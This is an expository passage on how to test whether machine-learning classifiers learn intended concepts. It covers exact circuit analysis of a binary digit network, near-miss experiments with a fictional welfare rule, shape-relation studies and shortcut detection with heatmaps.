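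The proof about fooling inputs also works under constraints. Suppose the classifier outputs yes for every input that has a given set of values and satisfies the constraints. If the concept doesn't apply to all of those inputs, at least one of them is a fooling input. This answers the objection, provided that every input the classifier might receive satisfies the constraints.

Constraints taken from the training data can fail this condition. Drawings exist for every combination of C, F and R, so the rectangle example has no true constraints. But someone who looked only at the collected examples might conclude that all drawings are rectangles or triangles. Under that constraint, all 64 rules that fit the examples, including the intended rule and "F or R", have the same sufficient reasons for accepting a rectangle, {F} and {R}, because the rules differ only on drawings that the constraint excludes.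 The explanation would then reveal no more about the missing properties than the test score does.

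## A digit classifier whose decisions rest on a few pixels

Exact explanations are easiest to get for a classifier small enough to compile into a logical circuit. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) trained several such classifiers on real handwriting. They compiled each one into a circuit that gives the same answer as the network on every possible image.

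### The network

The images come from USPS, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 16 by 16 pixels, and the researchers converted every pixel to black or white, with the digit in white. They trained each network to distinguish only two digits, such as 0 and 1.

The network has two convolution layers. The first moves a 3 by 3 filter across the image in steps of two pixels, which gives a 7 by 7 grid of outputs. The second moves a 2 by 2 filter across that grid, also in steps of two, which gives a 3 by 3 grid. A final neuron combines these nine outputs into one answer. Each of the nine depends on a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels in the image.

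Like the earlier linear classifier, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs. It also adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function. The researchers used the sigmoid σ during training, then replaced it with a step function, which outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Every neuron then has only zeros and ones as inputs and outputs, so the network is equivalent to a table with 2^256 rows, one for each possible input.

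### From a neuron to a circuit

Shi and colleagues illustrate the translation with a neuron that has three inputs, A, B and C. Their weights are 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and the bias is −0.52, so the neuron outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
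| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

If C is 0, either A or B is enough. If C is 1, the neuron needs both. As a formula, this is

(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B).

In other words, the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of three conditions hold: A is 1, B is 1, and C is 0. This rule leaves out the exact weights, and a neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1 has the same table.

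The formula also makes counting easy. Its two halves can't both be true, because they require different values of C, so we can add their counts. Within each half, the parts joined by "and" involve different variables, so we can multiply their counts. The first half is true for 1 × 3 = 3 inputs and the second for one, so the formula is true for four of the eight. If a circuit has these two properties throughout, a program can count the inputs that lead to a 1 in time proportional to the circuit's size, even when there are far too many inputs to list.

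The researchers turned each neuron into a circuit and connected the circuits in the same way as the neurons in the network. The combined circuit doesn't automatically have the two properties, so a compiler rebuilt it gate by gate, starting from the pixels, as a sentential decision diagram, a type of circuit that does. For the network that separates 0 from 1, the result had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, which is tiny compared with the equivalent table of 2^256 rows. However, compilation can fail by producing a circuit too large to store.

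### Three white pixels

The network that tells 0 from 1 reached 98.74 per cent accuracy. Shi and colleagues took one correctly classified image of each digit from the test set and computed the shortest sufficient reason for its classification. For the 0, this reason was three white pixels. As long as those three are white, the network classifies the image as 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are.

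There are 2^253 ways to fill in the other pixels, or about 1.4 × 10^76. The network therefore classifies at least one eighth of all possible images as 0. These images include an entirely white image and a black image with three white dots.

The number is weaker evidence against the network than it seems. The network has to label every image 0 or 1, even though most possible images look like static. Even a classifier that never confused a real 0 with a real 1 would have to put at least 2^255 images in one of the two classes.

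Images that do show one of the two digits provide better evidence. The researchers kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest so that the picture looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. The shortest reason for the 1 was larger, with three patches of black pixels to the left and right and two white pixels in the centre. When the researchers kept all of these and filled in the rest so that the picture looked like a 0, the network classified it as a 1. Both pictures are fooling inputs, and the lack of a "neither" option can't explain these errors, because the right answer was available.

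Because of the three-pixel reason, the network answers 0 whenever all three pixels are white, so at least one of them must be black in any image it classifies as a 1. Turning the black ones white changes the answer, so no decision in favour of 1 has a robustness above 3. A handwritten 1 with three extra white specks will normally still look like a 1. Nearly all of the network's correct decisions on 1s in the test set can therefore be reversed by an adversarial example that differs in three pixels or fewer.

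This weakness hardly affected the test score. The network misclassifies any 1 with all three pixels white, but it made errors on only 1.26 per cent of the test images, so such 1s make up at most that share of the test set. Handwritten 1s in the collection rarely had all three pixels white, and the test images came from the same collection.

Shi and colleagues selected the 0 they explained. This doesn't affect the argument, because the guarantee covers all images with those three white pixels, but it means we can't tell from this example how typical such a short reason is. They don't give the distribution of lengths over the test set, and they say only that the results for other pairs of digits were similar.

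### Maps of the whole network

Shi and colleagues also drew two maps of how each pixel affects the network. The first, the marginal grid, gives the probability that a pixel is white in an image that the network classifies as a 1, with all such images counted equally. Computing this by brute force would require checking 2^256 images, but with the circuit it takes only a few counts. Pixels in the middle were somewhat more likely to be white, as one would expect for a 1. The researchers rescaled the map's colours for clarity, so its contrasts don't show how large the differences are.

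The second map, the unateness grid, shows the direction in which each pixel can change the answer. A pixel is positively unate if turning it from black to white can change the answer from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, and negatively unate if the opposite holds. This is the monotone assumption from the rectangle example, applied to one pixel at a time. Most pixels were unate in one direction or the other, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the network's overall behaviour is still relatively simple. The remaining pixels either could change the answer in both directions or had no effect.

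Many of the unused pixels lie along the right and bottom edges because of the layer sizes. The 3 by 3 filter covers only columns 1 to 15, because its next step would take it off the image. The 2 by 2 filter leaves out the last column of the resulting 7 by 7 grid for the same reason, which excludes columns 14 and 15 as well. The same happens with the rows. The network therefore ignores the last three columns and the last three rows, 87 of the 256 pixels, whatever data it is trained on.

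Another block of pixels, closer to the middle, is unused for a different reason. These pixels feed into only one position of the second layer, and the final neuron's circuit shows that this position's output never affects the result. This can happen even when the output's weight isn't zero, as with the weaker feature in the linear example.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the network does not learn the conceptual difference between a 0 and a 1, and that it identifies the subsets of pixels that best separate the training images. The fooling images support the first claim, at least by the behavioural standard. The second claim goes further than the evidence, because the circuit shows which pixels determine the answer, but the researchers did not check whether other pixels would have separated the training images better. They are more careful in writing that this kind of learning "perhaps"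 explains why neural networks are sometimes easy to fool. The hedge is appropriate, because researchers have proposed other causes.

A separate experiment in the same paper shows how little the task demands. Shi and colleagues trained a single neuron on all 256 pixels to distinguish 0 from 1. With two digits of precision in its weights, it averaged 98.6 per cent accuracy over ten random seeds, and with one digit it still reached about 97.8 per cent. A single neuron only adds up weighted pixels, so it can't check whether the white ones form a closed ring. It was nevertheless almost as accurate as the network with two convolution layers. (Precision mattered much more to the compiler, which ran out of memory on all ten neurons at five digits.)

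### Two networks for 1 and 2

For the digits 1 and 2, the researchers trained two networks with the same architecture and different random seeds, then compared their robustness. They define model robustness as the average over all possible inputs,

(1/2^n) Σ r(x),

where r(x) is the robustness of the decision on x.

To compute model robustness, they start with all the images that the network assigns to one class. They keep only those that stay in the set whichever single pixel changes, then repeat this with the images that are left. An image that drops out in round k has a robustness of k, and the circuit lets them count the images in each round. The example neuron outputs 1 for four inputs. Three of them drop out in the first round because they meet only two of the neuron's three conditions. The fourth, with A and B at 1 and C at 0, meets all three and drops out in the second round. The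 inputs that give a 0 mirror these, so the model robustness is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Nodes in the circuit | 1,298 | 203 |

The accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, but the first network's model robustness is more than three times the second's. As Darwiche points out, the second network's maximum of 13 means that changing 13 well-chosen pixels can reverse any decision it makes. For a 1 and a 2 in the test set, changing a single pixel was enough.

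The average over all 2^256 images is a poor guide to handwriting because most of those images look like static. It also depends on how evenly a network divides the static between its two classes. A classical theorem about distances between strings of bits implies that a classifier that puts half of all 256-pixel images in each class can't have a model robustness above about 7. The first network can reach 11.77 only because it assigns a large majority of all images to the same digit, which leaves most of them far from any image in the other class. On the test images, the first network is still more robust, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3.

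Shi and colleagues prefer the more robust of two similarly accurate networks because it should better withstand noise and deliberate changes. This makes sense for stray specks, but a decision can also be robust because the classifier ignores a property it should check, as with the rectangles. Shi and colleagues also suggest using robustness to examine individual training examples. Those with very low robustness may be anomalous or may point to a weakness in the classifier, and those with very high robustness show what the classifier treats as typical of a digit.

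Like the seed experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, this comparison shows that networks with the same architecture and training data can learn quite different rules. It is weaker evidence, because it includes only two networks and their accuracies differ more.

### Exact analysis of larger networks

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the three-pixel result. Other researchers have analysed binary networks exactly, but their difficulty in doing so shows how much Shi and colleagues' analysis depended on their network being small.

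*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact translation of a deep network into a Boolean formula. They used a SAT solver on the formula to check whether small changes to an image could change the network's classification, and the method worked for medium-sized image classifiers. A SAT solver answers one yes-or-no question at a time. Compilation is harder, but it also makes it possible to compute the counts needed for the two maps and the average robustness. Shi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the size of network a method can handle and the depth of the analysis.

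The closest later work is *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which compiled networks that recognise all ten digits of MNIST. When it allowed every possible input, the largest network it could compile had 36 inputs. Compiling that network took about three hours and 153 million nodes, and the network was right on only 27 per cent of test images. A network with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit. The network of Shi and colleagues had 256 inputs, yet its circuit was far smaller, probably because each of its filters covers only a few pixels and it has a single output.

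For networks that take the full 784-pixel MNIST image as input, Zhang and colleagues analysed only images that differ from a chosen one in at most six pixels. They examined one image of each digit with a network that was 88 per cent accurate. For eight of the ten images, no change of up to six pixels altered the answer. The network misclassified the 5 from the start, and changing a single pixel was enough to alter its answer for the 1. Most decisions in this small sample were therefore more robust than the two-digit network's decisions for 1, all of which can be changed by altering three pixels.

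In another test, with a network that was 87 per cent accurate, Zhang and colleagues let only the top row of pixels vary in an image of a 1. Some settings of that row guaranteed that the network would classify the image as a 2, and others guaranteed a 5. The top row of an MNIST image is normally empty margin, so the network's answer depended on pixels that have nothing to do with the digit.

Since then, progress has been faster on questions about the neighbourhood of one image than on questions about all images. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) write that existing combinatorial methods still apply only to toy-sized binary networks with hundreds of neurons. Their own solver outputs a proof with each result, and a separate program checks it. They obtained checked proofs for 99 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in their benchmark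 where no counterexample exists, and for 86 per cent of the questions about the approximate number of counterexamples. Early on, the proofs exposed a bug in the solver that was hard to find by ordinary testing.

A network can also be built as a circuit from the start. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses networks made of two-input logic gates. During training, each gate is an adjustable mixture of the 16 possible operations on two bits, and in the finished network it performs one of them. The paper then translates the network into a formula for a SAT solver, which can check properties such as fairness and robustness over all inputs.

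For ordinary networks, whose inputs and activations aren't limited to 0 and 1, explanations come with a much narrower guarantee. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) computed sufficient reasons for MNIST images that hold only if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 0.05. On average, these contained 114 of the 784 pixels for a convolutional network and 224 for a fully connected one. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) analysed a network with about 230,000 activations and allowed changes of up to 0.25. The standard type of explanation took nearly four hours per MNIST image and contained 452 pixels on average.

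These sets are much larger than three pixels, even though they guarantee much less. Their size is not reliable evidence that bigger networks rely on more of the image, because the methods look for a minimal set, which may be far larger than the smallest one. The methods also keep a pixel whenever the solver runs out of time before showing that it is unnecessary. Using a faster type of explanation that marks such cases separately, De Palma and colleagues found an average of 457 pixels per MNIST image. For 249 of these, the solver could not determine whether the pixel was needed.

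## Experiments in which the true rule is known

Nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a 0, so people who study digit classifiers have to judge fooling inputs by eye. Researchers avoid this problem by writing the rule themselves and generating examples from it. They can then test a classifier on each property separately, as with the near misses for rectangles.

### A fictional welfare benefit

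In 1993, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon invented a benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated his experiment with modern software. A person is eligible if all six conditions hold:

- she is at least 60, or he is at least 65;
- the person has paid at least four of the last five contributions;
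- the person is the patient's spouse;
- the person is not absent from the UK;
- the person has less than £3,000 in capital;
- the person lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

These conditions use 12 features, such as age and distance. Each record also has 52 random numbers unrelated to eligibility. The networks were small, with one to three hidden layers, and the simplest had 12 hidden units.

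Half the people in the ordinary data are eligible. The rest fall into six equal groups, each of which fails one chosen condition. Their other features are random, so most fail several more conditions. In Bench-Capon's data, ineligible people failed 4.1 conditions on average. His networks scored between 98.75 and 99.25 per cent on this kind of data, and those of Steging and colleagues scored about 99 per cent.

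Such a score requires only part of the rule. Suppose a classifier ignores the age and distance conditions and checks only the other four. A random person has paid enough contributions with probability 6/32, is the spouse with probability 1/2, is in the country with probability 1/2 and has little enough capital with probability 0.3. Only about 1.4 per cent of random people meet all four conditions, so the classifier rejects nearly everyone in the two groups chosen to fail on age or distance, although it checks neither. Together those groups make up a sixth of the data, so the classifier is about 99.77 per cent accurate overall. Bench-Capon's own figure for four of the six conditions was 98.95 per cent.

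Steging and colleagues built dedicated test sets to find out which conditions a network had learned. In the test set for age, every person satisfies the other five conditions, while age and gender vary over their whole range, so only the age condition can determine the answer. The test set for distance works the same way. The researchers also used a harder kind of data, introduced by Bench-Capon, in which every ineligible person is a near miss who fails exactly one condition.

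The table shows average accuracy over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer. The last row is the calculated score of the rule that ignores age and distance.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 with near misses | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
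| 50,000 with near misses | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| (Rule without age and distance) | 99.8% | 83.3% | 42.5% | 50.0% |

The networks trained on ordinary cases had barely learned the two conditions. In the age test, 57.5 per cent of people are ineligible, so a classifier that rejected everybody would have scored higher than the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Training on near misses helped greatly, but with 2,400 examples it also lowered the ordinary test score by almost three points. A developer who looked only at that score would therefore have picked the network that had learned the rule less well.

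The way the data were generated explains most of this. In 2,400 ordinary cases, we should expect only one or two people who fail on age alone and about one who fails on distance alone. Even 50,000 ordinary cases contain only about 29 of the first kind and 22 of the second. Everyone else who fails one of these conditions also fails another, so a network can reject them without using that condition. The near-miss data contain 200 people who fail on age alone and 200 who fail on distance alone.

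A control experiment supports this explanation. Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to the age and distance conditions, so each condition alone now decided roughly one case in ten. Networks with two hidden layers, trained on ordinary data, scored 99.9 per cent on the age test and 98.1 per cent on the distance test, so they could learn both conditions. However, the simpler version also left out the 52 random numbers, so the rule was not the only difference between the two experiments.

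A network can score well even on near misses and still have learned the wrong thresholds. After training on near misses, Bench-Capon's networks scored about 98 per cent on that kind of data, yet they accepted women from about age 45 and men from about 50, when the correct ages were 60 and 65. People who fail only on age make up a twelfth of the test set. If their ages are spread evenly, about a quarter of them fall in the 15-year gap, so the error lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points. Bench-Capon found it by using test cases in which only one condition could fail. When Steging and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 near-miss examples, the networks learned the correct age thresholds.

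### Importance scores and later legal experiments

Methods that score the importance of each feature revealed only some of these faults. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and the similar method LIME to the welfare networks. With 2,400 ordinary training cases, SHAP gave little or no importance to gender, patient type and distance, which correctly suggested that something was missing. With 50,000, it rated patient type and distance as important, although the network scored only 64 per cent on the distance test. The network used both features but combined them wrongly. Distance alone doesn't indicate eligibility, because living far away counts against the spouse of an in-patient and in favour of the spouse of an out-patient. Separate scores for each feature can't show whether a network has learned how the two combine.

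Steging and colleagues found a similar fault in networks trained on a real law. Two articles of the Dutch civil code set out when a person must repair damage to someone else. The researchers expressed these articles as five conditions on ten yes-or-no features, which allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about a third of those cases, scored 98 to 99 per cent on the ordinary test.

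One condition for a duty is that the act can be attributed to the person. In the test for this condition, 87.5 per cent of cases satisfied it, and the networks classified essentially all of those correctly. Their overall accuracy was 91 to 94 per cent, so they must have wrongly imposed a duty in roughly half to three quarters of the remaining cases. The paper puts this share at 87.5 per cent, which is inconsistent with its accuracy figures. Networks trained on examples of every possible case learned the condition almost perfectly, but a lookup table would have done just as well.

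In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) trained networks on artificial court cases about the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. They generated the cases from legal experts' description of this right as five issues that depend on 32 facts. They scored each network by a correlation between its answers and the correct ones, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Networks trained on 5,000 ordinary cases scored 99.5 on the ordinary test, but only 93.1 and 94.9 on the dedicated tests for the two most complex issues. When every training case without a violation failed on exactly one issue, those scores rose to 98.3 and 99.1, and the ordinary score also rose slightly.

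The gain was largest with small training sets. The researchers also flipped facts at random to imitate outdated or inconsistent rulings. The near misses still tended to help on the dedicated tests until about 40 per cent of the facts were wrong, so they may be useful with messy data, although the cases were artificial in other ways.

The group has also tested language models with generated puzzles. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025), one witness makes a statement, a second calls the first a liar, a third may call the second a liar, and so on. The models are told to believe witnesses unless someone testifies that they are lying. The first statement is then credible if the chain has an odd number of witnesses.

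GPT-4o answered 72 per cent of these puzzles correctly, for chains of up to 25 witnesses. It did well on odd chains and poorly on even chains of four or more, because it tended to accept the first witness's statement as true. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model designed for reasoning, solved all 75 puzzles it received. It also solved 91.6 per cent of 262 harder puzzles with branching accusations, and in each of its 22 errors it accepted a witness's statement that it should have rejected. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. Scoring odd and even chains separately is still useful, because it revealed a pattern of errors that was not visible in the overall score.

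### Circles made of corners

Researchers can draw pictures of shapes in which two candidate features conflict, even though they can't list every feature a network might use. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, rearranged the parts of objects, which kept small stretches of outline but destroyed the overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Changing the small details of the outline ruined the networks' accuracy but caused people no difficulty.

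Those networks had learned from photographs, which may be possible to classify without using overall shape. For *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), Baker, Lu and colleagues therefore trained networks on outlines of circles and squares. They used 16,000 drawings of many sizes and positions, and started with AlexNet, a convolutional network already trained on photographs. The error rate on held-out drawings was 1.7 per cent when they retrained only the last layer and 1.0 per cent when they retrained the whole network.

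A circle differs from a square both in its overall form and in every small piece of its outline, which is curved instead of straight or cornered. A network can use either difference to separate the training classes perfectly. The researchers made eight test shapes in which the overall form matched one class and the small pieces of outline matched the other: squares with edges made of little half-circles, and circles made of little corners.

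Both versions of the network classified every square made of curves as a circle. They also classified the larger circles made of corners as squares, with high confidence. They used overall form only when the corners were very small, perhaps because the corners blended into a smooth curve. A second network, VGG-19, also classified six of the eight shapes by their local pieces. Eight pictures are a small test, but the results were consistent across networks and both kinds of training.

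Next, Baker and colleagues trained the networks on circles and squares built from many different elements, so that the local pieces no longer predicted the class. This is like adding near misses to the training data, and the networks gave many more answers that matched the overall form. But a further experiment found that they still weren't sensitive to how the elements were arranged, so they had apparently learned another shortcut in place of the one the new data removed.

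### Inside, outside and the number of sides

The same laboratory later asked whether networks had a wider problem with relations between parts of a picture. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023), one task used drawings with one closed figure, 22 open fragments of outline and a red dot. The network had to decide whether the dot was inside the closed figure. The answer depends on closedness, the property C that a classifier of rectangles and triangles does not need to check.

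AlexNet reached 74 per cent accuracy on held-out drawings when all its weights could change, and the deeper ResNet-50 reached 99.8 per cent. When the researchers made the outlines slightly more irregular, AlexNet fell to 63 per cent and ResNet-50 to 76.7 per cent, although the rule for whether a dot is inside a figure had not changed. The researchers suspected that the networks relied on how close the dot was to an outline. When they enlarged the closed figure, which moved the dot away from its edge, accuracy fell again.

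Another task showed two polygons, one with a dot in it, and the answer depended on whether the polygon with the dot had more sides than the other. Networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but performed at chance on polygons with six to ten. People learned all the relations in the study from relatively few examples and applied them to new shapes without difficulty. A network that fails this way has not learned to compare numbers of sides, even if it gets every triangle, square and pentagon right.

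### Same or different

Researchers have studied sameness more than any other relation. A network receives two shapes and must classify them as identical or different. Any shape can appear in either class, so recognising familiar shapes is not enough to solve the task. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* observes that relational concepts like this one seem harder for feed-forward networks than concepts based on an object's appearance.

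Early networks did badly on same-different tasks, and *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) concluded that they solved them by rote memorisation. Deeper networks later exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on a standard version of the task, according to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*. Others had cited the 2018 results as evidence that feed-forward networks could not learn the relation at all, as Funke and colleagues recount, but this was premature.

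Puebla and Bowers (2021) tested whether those high scores meant that networks had learned the relation. They trained networks on one style of drawing and tested them on others. The networks succeeded only when the new images resembled the training images pixel by pixel, and even subtle differences could reduce their accuracy to chance. Nautilus reports that changing the thickness of the outlines from one pixel to two was often enough to take a network from near perfect to barely above chance. According to *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), the networks coped with new irregular shapes and with regular polygons, but tended to fail on lines and arrows.

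In the published version, *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022), Puebla and Bowers report the same failures even after more varied training, which covered a wide range of drawing styles. A network designed specifically for relational reasoning also failed. They conclude that the convolutional networks of the time could not learn the relation.

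Baker and colleagues found something similar with 20 rounded shapes. AlexNet reached 82 per cent on held-out pictures of those shapes, 58 per cent on new shapes of the same kind and 50 per cent on pairs of rectangles, all of which it called "same". Six students learned the task within 150 examples and did about as well on the new shapes and the rectangles. ResNet-50 never exceeded 56 per cent, even on the original shapes. Similar networks had exceeded 99 per cent elsewhere, so a network's failure to learn a task may be due to the training settings, which makes it weaker evidence of a limit than a failure to generalise after successful training.

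More recent papers report more encouraging results. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) argues that some networks learn a version of the relation that carries over to new kinds of image. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tests networks that represent each object separately and finds them only partly better on images unlike those used in training. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) finds that ordinary convolutional networks, which had failed before, can learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many related tasks so that it learns new ones more easily.

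The conclusion from 2022 was therefore too strong, at least as a claim about what such networks can ever learn. In *When Models See Wholes* (May 2026), Doshi, Fel and colleagues still described it as an open question whether any network perceives whole shapes as people do. These experiments also used specialised vision networks, so they don't establish how well the large general-purpose models of 2026 judge sameness.

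### From rectangles to ellipses

Some networks easily transfer what they learn to new shapes. Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016), in *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning*, trained GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, from scratch to tell upright filled rectangles from flat ones. They then tested it on upright and flat ellipses, which it had never seen. With about 100 training images per class, it classified the ellipses almost perfectly, and even with 10 its accuracy averaged about 90 per cent.

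The network had learned something that rectangles and ellipses share. It only had to learn to distinguish tall shapes from wide ones. It didn't need to learn what a rectangle is, because every training image in both classes showed one. Closed outlines, four straight sides and right angles therefore couldn't help it tell the classes apart.

It could even have done this without representing the whole shape. On a grid of pixels, each column of a filled rectangle or ellipse has one border at the top and one at the bottom, so a shape w pixels wide has 2w small pieces of horizontal border. Similarly, a shape h pixels tall has 2h pieces of vertical border. A network could count the pieces of each kind and compare the totals. This works equally well for both shapes, and each piece is visible in a tiny patch of the picture.

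Other tests suggest that what the network learned depended heavily on the training images. When Stabinger and colleagues trained it on rectangle outlines and tested it on filled rectangles, it did much worse than it had on ellipses, and more training images did not make the results more consistent. A network that only compared the total vertical border with the total horizontal border would have passed this test, since an outline that is taller than it is wide also has more vertical border. Adding ellipse outlines to the training set helped slightly, and training on outlines of random shapes helped more.

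In the hardest test, the shapes were filled with stripes that ran at right angles to the shape. With many training images, some copies of the network were perfect and others did no better than chance. Nothing during training indicated which copies would succeed. Similarly, the test scores of D'Amour and colleagues' networks gave little indication of how they would do in stress tests.

### Patterns that the designers did not intend

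Even when researchers write the rule for a task, there may be other ways to get the right answers. Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016), in *25 years of CNNs*, trained GoogLeNet and LeNet, a much older network, on 20 visual puzzles with computer-generated images. GoogLeNet solved the puzzles that depended on the position, size or grouping of shapes almost perfectly. On the puzzles that required comparing shapes, both networks mostly performed at chance, but GoogLeNet scored 86, 91 and 95 per cent on three of them.

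The researchers suspected that the program that drew the images had left some clue in them, so they generated new versions of the three puzzles in which all the shapes were identical and comparing them could not help. GoogLeNet still scored 85, 90 and 93 per cent, so it had evidently been using an accidental pattern all along. In another puzzle, LeNet had to decide whether shapes were exact copies or mirror images. It scored 98 per cent on images of 64 by 64 pixels but 50 per cent at 128 by 128, which suggests that the smaller images also contained an accidental clue.

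Success on an artificial task therefore needs as much scrutiny as success on photographs. A particularly good check, used by Stabinger and colleagues, is to remove the information that the intended rule requires. If the network still succeeds, it can't be using that rule. The check is easier for tables such as the welfare data, because all the features are known and we can calculate what an incomplete rule would score.

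The failures also depend on how the researchers generated their data. The welfare networks ignored age and distance because the data included so few people for whom those conditions alone decided eligibility. A real benefits office might see many such people, since those who are obviously ineligible may not apply. The experiment shows that a network can reach 99 per cent accuracy while largely ignoring two of six conditions, but not how common this is among real classifiers.

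Dedicated test sets are also hard to use with real cases, because someone has to know the conditions and find them in the data. For the fair-trial experiments, real judgments and their outcomes were available online, but Steging and colleagues generated artificial cases instead, because legal experts would have had to read each judgment and mark the 32 facts by hand.

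## Photographs, medical scans and large language models

Steging and colleagues could test their welfare networks one condition at a time because they had the whole rule in writing. No such rule exists for photographs and X-rays, so researchers usually find out which parts of a picture the classifier's answer depends on, then judge whether those parts are relevant to the concept.

### Heatmaps and Clever Hans

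A heatmap colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output, such as the score for "horse", and works back through the layers. At each step it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares R_p add up to the output f(x):

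Σ R_p = f(x).

In the earlier linear classifier, a logit of 10 divides easily into 9 from the strong feature and 1 from the weak one. In a deep network, the important parts differ from picture to picture. One ship's heatmap may highlight the sails and another's the bow.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both did very well on the test pictures of horses. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horse pictures.

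To test this suspicion, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures. This greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They call such a classifier a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners.

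Since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, the classifier must have had other ways of recognising them. Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so the team wrote a program that groups similar ones. It found four strategies for labelling a picture "horse", which relied on the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and surroundings such as wooden hurdles.

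The same program found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on the horses. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of any that weren't square. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without spotting this.

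### Answers that survive the loss of most pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that networks could also classify pictures from scattered pixels that, unlike source tags and blue borders, mean nothing to people. They call this overinterpretation.

Their method looks for a small set of pixels S that keeps the network's confidence in its answer above a threshold τ when a neutral value replaces all the other pixels:

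f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where f_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c. The procedure tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, and repeats. The pixels that last longest form the set. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 525,000 evaluations of the network, but one of 299 by 299 would take about four billion. For larger photographs, Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient to rank all the pixels at once and masked many at a time. The resulting sets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

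On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the sets of pixels needed for 99 per cent confidence averaged less than 5 per cent of the picture, or about 50 pixels. The researchers then kept exactly 5 per cent of every picture and measured accuracy.

| Network | Whole pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
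| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people who saw only the selected pixels of 100 pictures named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and people get about 94 per cent on whole pictures.

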